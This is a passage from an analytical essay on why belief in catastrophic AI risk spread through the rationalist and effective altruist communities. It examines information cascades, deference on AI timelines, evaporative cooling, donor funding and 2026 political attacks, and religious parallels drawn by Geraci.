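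Suppose each person's signal is right 70% of the time and the two options start out equally likely to be correct. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Ann chooses first and follows her signal. Bob can work out her signal from her choice. If his signal agrees, he chooses the same option, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Carol chooses third. If Ann and Bob made the same choice, she should copy them even against her own signal, because Ann certainly had evidence for that option and Bob probably did.

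| Ann and Bob's choices | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5% | Everyone copies the right answer |
| Both wrong | 19.5% | Everyone copies the wrong answer |
| One of each | 21% | Carol starts afresh, as if she were Ann |

The top figure combines a 49% chance that both signals are right with a 10.5% chance that only Ann's is and Bob's coin falls her way. After a split, the process repeats with the next pair until one option leads by two, and from then on everyone copies. For a signal that is right with probability *p*, the chance that the group settles on the right answer is

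p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which comes to 75.3% when *p* is 0.7. About one group in four therefore ends up wrong.

Carol would have made the same choice whatever her signal was, so Dan learns nothing from it. He copies for the same reason she did, and so does the hundredth person. Agreement among a hundred people is then no more evidence than agreement between the first two. If 101 people instead wrote down their signals before talking and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about once in 77,000 tries.

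A leader who knows slightly more than everyone else can make a group less accurate. Suppose Ann's signal is right 71% of the time. When Bob's signal disagrees with hers, he now copies her instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him copies her too, so the group is right 71% of the time, down from 75% when her signal was no better than anyone else's. The group gains from her advantage only if she is right more than 75% of the time. If Yudkowsky has played Ann's part on LessWrong, the effect on the group's accuracy depends heavily on how much better his judgement is than his readers'.

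The model also predicts that cascades break easily. When Carol copies against her own signal, she gives the popular option only a 57% chance of being right, and one more piece of public evidence against it would make the people after her follow their own signals again. But the number of people who believe in AI risk has grown, even though critics have published objections since 2000 and AI has developed along lines Yudkowsky hadn't expected. Many believers may have their own reasons, and rapid progress in AI has given them new evidence that doesn't depend on copying. Members may also face penalties for disagreeing, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity is much sturdier where people punish those who deviate.

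Experiments give another reason to doubt that pure copying explains much. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments on games like this one and found that people follow others too little. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. Carol's odds are about 1.3 to 1, so the average player in her position would have trusted their own signal, and Dan would have learned something from that choice. But these were games with money at stake, and a newcomer reading a famous author may be much more willing to follow.

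Cascades also depend on people not seeing each other's evidence, but LessWrong's members publish their reasons at length. In the model, if everyone can see everyone else's evidence, the group almost certainly settles on the right answer eventually. The risk of a cascade is greatest when people learn a conclusion without the reasons for it, as when a friend changes career to work on AI safety, or someone at a party mentions the year they expect human-level AI.

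### Whom members follow

Members call their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive "timelines". In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quoted a timeline had worked it out themselves. If so, members were treating each other's numbers as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people", and were probably overconfident as a result.

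That October, Clarke and a colleague asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong to name the three people they deferred to most on timelines, and 91 replied. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had written a long report estimating when transformative AI might arrive. Both came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everybody else. The organisers thought Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had similar enough views to be grouped together, which further reduces the number of independent sources.

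"Myself" tied for the top answer, which suggests that many members think independently. But having a view of one's own is flattering, and commenters wondered how many respondents really had one. One respondent admitted to having probably claimed an independent view when they actually had some strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's dates and Kokotajlo's much earlier ones had "trickled down" to this person, who would have given both sets of dates less weight on first seeing them. Some of those who named a less famous forecaster may also have been following Cotra indirectly.

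The respondents were volunteers, and nobody knows how well they represent the forums' users. They were also answering a question about dates, and someone can take a date from Cotra and still have thought hard about whether intelligence brings good goals. The survey is better evidence of whom respondents defer to, who are mostly insiders, than of how much they defer. One commenter was surprised at how rarely respondents relied on the large surveys of AI researchers, but was also glad, because they doubted that AI researchers are much good at forecasting.

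Members have different impressions of how common deference is in the wider culture. One researcher recalled telling dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer and instead become experts on the main questions themselves. Another member had noticed little deference except among students and recent graduates. Both could be right, since newcomers have the least knowledge to rely on and more reason than others to agree with people who might hire them.

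### Who stays in the argument

Even members who think for themselves may be working from a lopsided set of arguments. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster in the effective altruism movement, pointed out that a small, clever community has spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into arguing that it isn't. People who find the idea absurd are unlikely to spend their careers arguing against it.

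A colleague in Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full time than attack it full time, so even a fair-minded inquirer will find that the defenders have an answer to every objection. In the same way, a sceptic who thinks of an objection to AI risk in an afternoon gets a reply that believers have refined for years. The objection might hold up much better if the sceptic also had years to work on it.

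This is a problem for the insiders' account, which treats survival in open debate as a sign of truth. But the same colleague conceded that biologists, too, have ready answers to creationists. The winners of a one-sided debate may be right, but winning is weaker evidence than it feels like from inside. Sempere himself thought estimates of 70% or 80% for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were too high, and put his own at around 10%.

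The economist Philip Trammell described a similar filter that sorts the listeners. Suppose the case for AI risk has five steps and each convinces 80% of the people who hear it. Of 1,000 people who begin, 200 give up at the first step, 160 at the second, and so on until 410 hear the last step and 328 accept it. Among those who have heard the whole case, 80% believe it, although only about a third of the original 1,000 would accept every step. Believers can also truthfully tell anyone who gave up at a step that most people who considered that step found it convincing.

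The filter makes some evidence hard to interpret. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. The arguments may persuade people who learn them, or people who aren't worried may not bother to learn them. To find out which, researchers would need to choose people regardless of their interest and have them read the whole case.

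Surveys of people already working in the field have the same problem. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The higher mean suggests that some gave much higher numbers, so they were unlikely to all be repeating one leader's estimate. But as one reader pointed out about timelines, people who think human-level AI is far off have little reason to become leaders in AI safety. Those who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit.

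### Evaporative cooling

Groups also change when people leave. Yudkowsky described how in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), named after a process in physics. A cloud of trapped atoms cools when only the fastest ones escape, because the average energy of the rest falls. When a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder, the first to leave are probably the members who already had doubts, who had also been holding the fanatics back.

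The group's average belief can then rise even if every member has become less sure. Suppose a group has ten members, five of them 90% confident and five 50% confident, for an average of 70%. If a prediction fails, everyone's confidence drops by ten percentage points, and four of the less confident members leave, the remaining six average about 73%.

Yudkowsky's examples include the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who split when her affair with her deputy came out, and a transhumanist mailing list where a few social democrats drove most of the libertarians away with insults. He concluded that groups should be slow to expel dissenters, because once the most extreme one has gone, somebody milder becomes the oddball. He even saw some use in "articulate trolls", because their presence makes ordinary disagreement look reasonable.

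He also drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of a flying-saucer group whose members supposedly believed more firmly after the saucers failed to arrive. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to show that this account is largely false. The leader recanted, the group broke up, and the researchers had interfered heavily in the events they described. Studies of other groups mostly found that the groups shrank or became less eager to recruit after a prophecy failed. Kelly also noted that groups that survive a failed prophecy get too much attention because they are easier to study than those that vanish.

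A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* quickly saw that this damages Yudkowsky's essay. It removes his best-known example, though the arithmetic still works. It is still uncertain how often a group that loses its doubters stays together long enough for the effect to matter.

In December 2022, a month after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum said the movement was probably going through evaporative cooling. FTX's founder had been one of its biggest donors. Some later departures had a different cause. One member wrote in 2026 that effective altruists who don't work on AI safety get less out of the community, professionally and socially, than they did in 2022. Another, who rejects forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon, felt alienated as AI came to dominate the movement. No prediction had failed in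 these cases. The believers' success seems to have pushed the doubters away, which would raise the average belief in the same way, though two accounts can't show how many people left.

### The case for deferring

Nobody can check everything, and following people who know more is often the best way to be right. Greg Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, took this further than most in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argued that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any other equally capable and well-informed person, and much less weight than an expert's.

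Lewis imagined Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about one of them. Adam is 80% sure it's an oak and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, having no reason to favour either. Lewis thought Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since the right answer can't depend on whose brain a person happens to have. Averaging helps more when there are more people, because the typical error of an average of independent guesses shrinks with the square root of their number. The average of a hundred such guesses is about ten times as accurate as a single guess.

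Averaging loses much of this benefit if the guesses aren't independent. In Lewis's example, Charlie also starts at 40%, and the average of the three original opinions is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after hearing Adam, and Charlie averages what people currently say, he gets 60%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis suggested that people keep two numbers, one for how things look to them and one for what they believe after allowing for everybody else's opinions. The first is usually more useful to publish. A commenter on the essay reported unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight in turn. The more each person relied on the average of earlier guesses, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

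Yudkowsky was writing against "modest epistemology" at about the same time. He wanted people to discuss an idea's merits before discussing who believes it, and he suspected that modesty was popular partly because of self-doubt and worries about status. On LessWrong, where Lewis posted the essay as Thrasymachus, one reader warned others not to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version.

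A more practical difficulty is deciding whom to defer to. In the early 1940s, most experts on explosives would have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew better. Lewis raised this case himself, along with a more troubling one. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who have spent the most time on the arguments about God, are theists, quite possibly because believers are more likely to choose the subject. Specialists in AI risk might resemble the physicists or the philosophers of religion. Deference is supposed to save outsiders from having to examine the arguments, but they can't tell which group the specialists resemble without doing so.

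Another of Lewis's readers thought a community that had worked hard to remove its biases was entitled to trust itself over outside experts, at least on some questions. This reply would be stronger if someone had shown that the work succeeded. Yudkowsky asked for a way to test that in 2009 because he didn't have one.

In his essay, Lewis argued that rationalists and effective altruists were far too ready to overrule outside experts such as economists and philosophers, yet within the movement he saw "agreement approaching fawning obeisance to a small set of people". If deference is rational because some people know more than others, members need evidence that the people they defer to are the ones who know more.

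### When deference works

All science depends on trust. A physicist at a particle collider relies on detectors, software and calculations that she couldn't check in a lifetime. But somebody has checked each of them, usually somebody she could name, and a rival team may have measured the same quantity with different equipment. A cascade can produce just as much agreement when nobody has checked.

Independence is the easiest part to arrange. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the juniors couldn't copy their elders. Forum members could similarly write down an estimate before they read Cotra's or Yudkowsky's. Giving a number also helps, because it can show small differences in people's evidence that are more easily hidden by a yes or no, or by a choice such as whether to change career.

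Clarke wanted members to keep a record of who had checked what, and suggested some honest ways of reporting a timeline. Someone might say that they had put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought but hadn't decided whether to accept its assumptions. Or they might admit to following Cotra because "she seems to have thought the most about it". If everyone did this, a reader could count the separate judgements behind a consensus. Neither forum requires this, and people who want to seem independent have a reason not to do it.

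Having been right about a subject is also a better qualification than having thought about it the most. Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky's forecasting record tried to replace reputation with results. When the research group Epoch compared timelines, it gave less weight to Cotra than Clarke's respondents did and more to Samotsvety and to Metaculus, a site that collects and scores forecasts. Samotsvety and Metaculus have both answered many questions whose outcomes are now known. Skill on those questions may not carry over to estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity. Nobody has a track record on that question, so members who defer on it still rely mostly on reputation.

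## The funding account, that donors and institutions build the shared belief

The places where people in AI safety earn their reputations need funding. Members who answered Clarke's survey on timelines named five people far more often than anyone else, and two of them, Cotra and Karnofsky, worked for Open Philanthropy. Supporters of the funding account doubt that this is a coincidence. They argue that the same few rich donors paid for the training and jobs of the researchers, forecasters and policy advisers whom outsiders see all reaching the same conclusion.

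Sociologists have developed the funding account in some detail. By 2026, officials in the Trump administration were using a cruder version of it to argue against regulating AI.

### Four places that recruit people and produce claims

An epistemic culture is the set of habits, tools and relationships that a group uses to gain knowledge and to judge whether it has succeeded. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina made the term well known in 1999 by comparing particle physics with molecular biology. Particle physicists spent years studying the errors of their own detectors, while molecular biologists were more likely to vary a failed experiment until it worked. Both groups were doing good science, so saying that a field has an epistemic culture is not a criticism.

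Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk, and longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of people in the far future, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas keep reaching the people who make decisions about AI.

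The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a student group, finds forums about the future of AI, and takes a job building language models while reading safety research on the same forums in the evenings. Eventually the student notices that one community has shaped their career and opinions, and increasingly shapes what companies, journalists and governments think too. Nobody in the story lies to the student or bribes them. Ahmed and her colleagues studied four kinds of activity that could produce such a life: career advice and forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

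80,000 Hours, an effective altruist website, advises readers on careers that could do a lot of good. Readers who choose AI safety have to learn the subject, and researchers share much of it on web forums without formal peer review. These readers post their own questions and first attempts at research on the same forums, and their posts soon help recruit other people.

Donors pay for much of the work that spreads these ideas. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff list online courses, fellowships, conferences and SERI MATS, a six-month programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. They say universities had no established programmes in the subject, so funders had no degrees or records of success to go by and had to build the missing institutions themselves.

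A forecast that human-level AI may be ten years away gives people a reason to change careers now, and some of them later make forecasts of their own. Open Philanthropy has paid outside forecasters as well as its own. In December 2022 it recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years to the Forecasting Research Institute. It wanted challenges to the assumptions behind its own grants, so it later gave the institute a $75,000 prize for an earlier tournament on existential risk, which it had not funded. The prize makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy was simply paying for agreement.

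Research papers reach people who would never read the forums. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others described problems that an ordinary machine learning researcher could work on. Campos and Schiff credit such research with bringing AI safety into mainstream academia. A student can join the field by publishing on one of these problems, without having any opinion about human extinction. Outsiders can also check the experiments. But much of the work still happens outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

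A funder can use a prize competition to pose a question, attract people who have never worked on it, and decide which answers are good. In 2022 the Future Fund, which drew on the FTX founder's fortune, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI. FTX then went bankrupt. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead told entrants that the prizes would probably never be paid and encouraged them to enter Open Philanthropy's contest the following year, which drew 135 entries. When a reader complained that the judges had strong and unusual views about AI, an organiser replied that they expected most entrants to share those views, and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style.

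Ahmed and her colleagues show how a community can keep itself going, but not how much of the belief the money caused. They chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so a reader can't tell whether AI safety depends on its donors more than other young fields do. Cancer research also has career advisers, forecasts, papers and prizes. Observing forums and contests also reveals little about what participants were thinking. Ahmed later began an interview study and presented early findings at UC Santa Cruz (2025).

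The place of publication also matters a little. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the introduction to the same journal issue argued that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. The contributors were probably somewhat suspicious of their subjects from the start, though suspicion sometimes helps people find things that friends overlook.

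Other researchers have since taken up the description. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds "overlapping funding networks" to the things that hold the community together. It also traces the community's influence into the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which the companies designed internally, without democratic debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits Ahmed and her colleagues with noticing how heavily the field relies on trust and reputation. As a remedy, it proposes a code under which researchers would share their materials publicly and document how others could verify their claims. This would help with experimental results, but it is less clear what anyone would verify in an argument about a machine that does not exist yet.

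### How funders came to see outsiders as experts

Interviews give a messier picture. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) combines three studies of effective altruist giving, to tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. The AI part draws on 46 interviews in California and England between 2016 and 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, and on 15 later interviews about AI safety.

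They use "philanthropic metric work" to mean building the scores and rankings that let donors compare causes. Effective altruists typically rank a cause by its importance, its tractability (how far extra effort would help) and its neglectedness (how little others are doing). The people who build the scores decide what goes into them. One effective altruist, for example, counted malaria among the neglected diseases, although specialists had coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that received less attention than malaria. Calculations like his helped the movement set its own priorities for global health without adopting the specialists' categories.

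Evidence can at least contradict such scores. In 2012 Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income, revised its estimate of what deworming pills achieve after outside reviewers found significant errors in the underlying figures. AI safety had no equivalent of a drug trial, and Taillandier and colleagues found that its funders relied mostly on intuition about how much good the work might do.

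Karnofsky's change of mind shows how the standard of expertise moved. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to the Singularity Institute, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views. He said he knew too little about AI research to give his own intuitions much weight, and few of the people who ought to know better endorsed the institute. By 2016 he had concluded that no academic field specialized in the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. After that, the lack of endorsements that had counted against the institute in 2011 hardly mattered.

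He may well have been right about who had thought hardest about the question. Very few academics had spent years on it, and a funder that waited for a proper discipline to form might have waited a long time. But Open Philanthropy had reached its view partly through informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm in public. It was presumably less likely to consult people who had considered the idea and were not concerned. One of its researchers also judged that neither surveys of experts nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI, so the funder had to rely heavily on its own judgement.

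Some interviews support the idea that belief spread from the top. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between the movement's leaders, who had become more interested in existential risk, and everyone else. Two other interviews count against the idea, though two anonymous interviewees can't show what was typical. A computer science professor said that if he moved into AI safety he would stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students. A graduate student had resisted the arguments because they clashed with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people.

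### Transhumanism presented as charity

Gleiberman (2023), a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives a harsher version of the account. *Effective Altruism*, a draft chapter issued as a working paper, calls the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Gleiberman argues that leaders and funders with a stake in AI and biotechnology took an old programme that sounded eccentric and presented it in the language of foreign aid.

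Gleiberman's account begins with the transhumanists who wanted to look more respectable than the Extropians. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the movement to win support by stressing safety, fairness and the need for government action. Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else, since a smarter-than-human machine might solve cancer, hunger and poverty.

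In 2003 Bostrom published a paper on "astronomical waste". He calculated that settling the nearby galaxies one second earlier would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He still concluded that somebody who wants to maximise the number of good lives should put reducing existential risk first, ahead of faster settlement, because a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it.

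According to Gleiberman, this let transhumanists promote a technology by warning about it. Gleiberman calls the tactic "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws early, on one's own terms, so that later attacks do less damage. If AI is both inevitable and dangerous, funding people to build it safely seems the sensible response, and people stop discussing the option of not building it. Effective altruism supplied the recruits, who came to buy malaria nets and later learned that future people far outnumber today's poor.

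The continuity is real, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky went from the Extropians list to Oxford and MIRI. The claim that their talk of safety was a disguise is much less convincing, because they were already arguing about the danger among fellow enthusiasts, who needed no reassurance, before Hughes recommended talking about safety. Good presentation may have contributed to their later prominence, but they seem to have believed what they were saying.

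Gleiberman's view that effective altruists oppose halting AI is also out of date, since some people in the field now want a moratorium. The 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's main donors. These measures would slow AI development. But donors to AI safety have also helped build the industry they worry about, whether or not they meant to. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

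### Adding up the money

Estimates of the total differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects some of the smaller funding estimates. 80,000 Hours put effective altruist spending on AI safety at about $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that people spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Larger figures come from opponents. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a small circle of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn and the founder of FTX, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Her later total of $2.879 billion includes some projected spending.

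The Bull Moose Project gave an even higher estimate. According to the New York Post's summary of its report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a network around Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has already spent $5.9 billion and has $37.8 billion more in public pledges.

| Amount | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist spending on AI safety in 2019 |
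| $330 million | Campos and Schiff | Open Philanthropy's grants to the field up to 2023 |
| Over $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, by 2025 | A few donors' giving to study or reduce existential risk from AI |
| $2.879 billion | Weiss-Blatt, later | A wider total that includes projections |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Spending by donors around Coefficient Giving |

The Post cited the last figure as evidence that "doomers" were spending a fortune. But according to the same summary, only about $611 million, roughly a tenth as much, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy called the Post's account deceptive. Weiss-Blatt's figures are more relevant, though a total for "studying or reducing" a risk can include funding for a laboratory that tests models as well as a group that lobbies Congress. Projections and pledges are weaker evidence still, because unspent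 money can't have persuaded anyone, except perhaps people who hope to receive it.

Academic work needs the same scrutiny. Taillandier and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI, $14 million to MIRI and $211 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The amounts for OpenAI and MIRI agree with other sources, but the CHAI figure is almost certainly a mistake, and a serious one for anyone citing the paper as evidence that a donor bought a university department. It would be almost two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's total giving to the field as counted by Campos and Schiff, and would leave only about $15 million of the $270 million for all other institutes, fellowships and courses over seven years.

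Much larger sums may be coming. One writer on the effective altruists' forum estimated that Anthropic's founders, staff and sympathetic investors have pledged or intend to give $100 billion to $200 billion. The founders' pledges are not legally binding. The writer expected the money to create a significant bias in Anthropic's favour. Members of the movement evidently take the funding account seriously when they think about their own future.

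### The campaign of 2026

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, cited Weiss-Blatt's research as proof that the public's distrust of AI was not organic, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The argument reached the top of the administration the following September. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, dates the start of senior officials' attacks on effective altruism to the middle of that month.

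The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. The administration feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Those are good reasons to distrust the accusers' motives, but they don't refute the accusation.

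A memo then began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, found that a political adviser outside the White House had written it, although some reports called it a White House memo. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to their interest in animal suffering, and of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the network's builders, under the heading "The Anthropic knot".

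Some of the personal ties behind this account are real. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who now works there. Dario Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. Personal ties like these are a fair reason to ask who checked whose judgement, but they can't show that warnings about AI are false or that the public got its fears from this group.

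The charge that donors manufactured public distrust has another weakness, which is that people had reasons to worry about AI that didn't depend on grant-funded reports. By September 2026 AI agents had hacked outside companies, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the officials' campaign began. Donors may have helped make the fear respectable, but the administration was also publicizing it.

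Critics on the left attacked the same donors for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The critics agree much more about who the donors are than about what they want. Depending on the critic, the donors are using fear of AI to stifle the industry, to enrich it, or to bring about a transhumanist future.

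In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement's leaders replied to criticism. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. If true, this would help explain why the Bull Moose Project's totals are so far apart, though Robinson gave no figures. The head of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if its story sometimes went untold. The lack of a leader is only a partial answer to the funding account, which requires a few large donors but no leader.

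### Whether the money came first

Money can't explain why the first believers accepted these ideas, because hardly anyone was paying for the main arguments when they took shape. The Extropians were debating what a superintelligence would want before the Singularity Institute existed, and Thiel's matching offer came more than five years after the institute's founding. Campos and Schiff describe a field that began modestly with a small group of private donors and changed in 2015, when Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's programme followed in 2016.

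The funding account explains the later growth better. A few hundred people on mailing lists could not have staffed institutes, trained hundreds of researchers or advised governments, and Campos and Schiff write that the importance of Open Philanthropy's funding is "difficult to overstate". Someone who entered the field after 2016 could easily have gone from a funded course to a funded fellowship to a funded job and met few people who thought the field was a mistake.

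The donors complicate the case for both sides. Their own grants can't have persuaded them, because they had to form their beliefs before they could pay to spread them. But earlier donors sometimes helped persuade those who came later. Karnofsky credited his change of mind partly to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which the donor Tallinn had co-founded, and Karnofsky went on to direct a much larger fortune than Tallinn's. The same few donors are still prominent, and a new fund announced in 2026 is getting its first money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

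Defenders of the field often reply that industry spends far more on the other side. That is clearly true of research and salaries, where Campos and Schiff describe a "massive inequality of resources" in the companies' favour, but it is not clearly true of politics. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the 2026 elections, while supporters of faster AI development spent less than their opponents had expected. Their main political fund, Leading the Future, still had more than $31 million at the end of June, but OpenAI's president had withdrawn a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a staff revolt. One donor on the safety side said he started giving because of what Leading the Future was doing.

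Many people who worry about AI also had financial reasons not to. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, resigned from Google in 2023 and cited the risks of AI as his main reason. Effective altruist grants don't explain his opinion well, and his reputation hardly depended on effective altruist forums.

A claim can also be true even if someone paid for it. Governments fund most climate science, and its finding that the climate is warming is still correct. The important question is whether people with the skill to find a mistake have a reason to look for one. AI companies have both the skill and a reason, since proof that their products could never threaten humanity would be very valuable to them. But many of their safety researchers came through the institutions that the donors built, and pro-industry political groups pay for advertisements and candidates, which do not help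 find flaws in an argument.

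## The religion and ideology accounts

Nobody was paying the Extropians to think about superintelligence in the 1990s. Some scholars of religion think the story itself attracted them, which resembles one that Jews and Christians have told for about two thousand years: the present world is corrupt, and a great change is coming soon that will end in salvation or ruin. Other critics see Friendly AI as part of an ideology that its followers carried from one group to the next. The two explanations rest on different evidence, though people often combine them.

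### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, worked out the religious comparison in detail. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, set popular books on robotics beside early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both kinds of author felt out of place in the present world, longed for a perfect one, and expected people to change so that they could live in it. The robotics books were mainly by Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci drew these parallels:

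| | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then die |
| What is coming soon | God defeats evil and founds a perfect kingdom | Machines far surpass human intelligence |
| What happens to people | They get glorified bodies and live forever | They copy their minds into machines and live forever |
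| What happens to the dead | God resurrects them | Machines simulate them |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there inevitably |

Geraci argues that centuries of apocalyptic religion have made the robotics authors' promises feel familiar to Western readers, including those who never go to church. Nearly all of these authors reject God, and Geraci doesn't accuse them of hiding a faith.

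Geraci's evidence that the promises spread is fairly good. In a survey he ran through robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one of these books. A committee of the US Congress discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report, and more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found. But much of this evidence shows attention rather than belief. Geraci counted a 2008 special report in an engineers' magazine as a sign of the movement's influence, although most of the report's contributors thought the Singularity was very far off or impossible. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the subject before.

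Geraci compared the West with Japan to show that religion helped cause the belief. Shinto finds sacred power in natural and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when Japanese factories installed their first robots. Geraci thought this background made it easier to welcome robots into ordinary life without hoping to escape into them. This is the right kind of evidence for his claim, but there is little of it. Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci himself said the comparison needed considerably more data.

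Geraci's account also fits Friendly AI less well than it fits Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil thought the great change was both inevitable and good. By 2001 Yudkowsky thought a good outcome depended on engineers getting a difficult design right, and that they could easily fail. Ancient prophets had no such doubt about God's kingdom. The case for Friendly AI also doesn't rely on copying minds into machines, which is central to Geraci's parallel, though many of its early supporters hoped for it.

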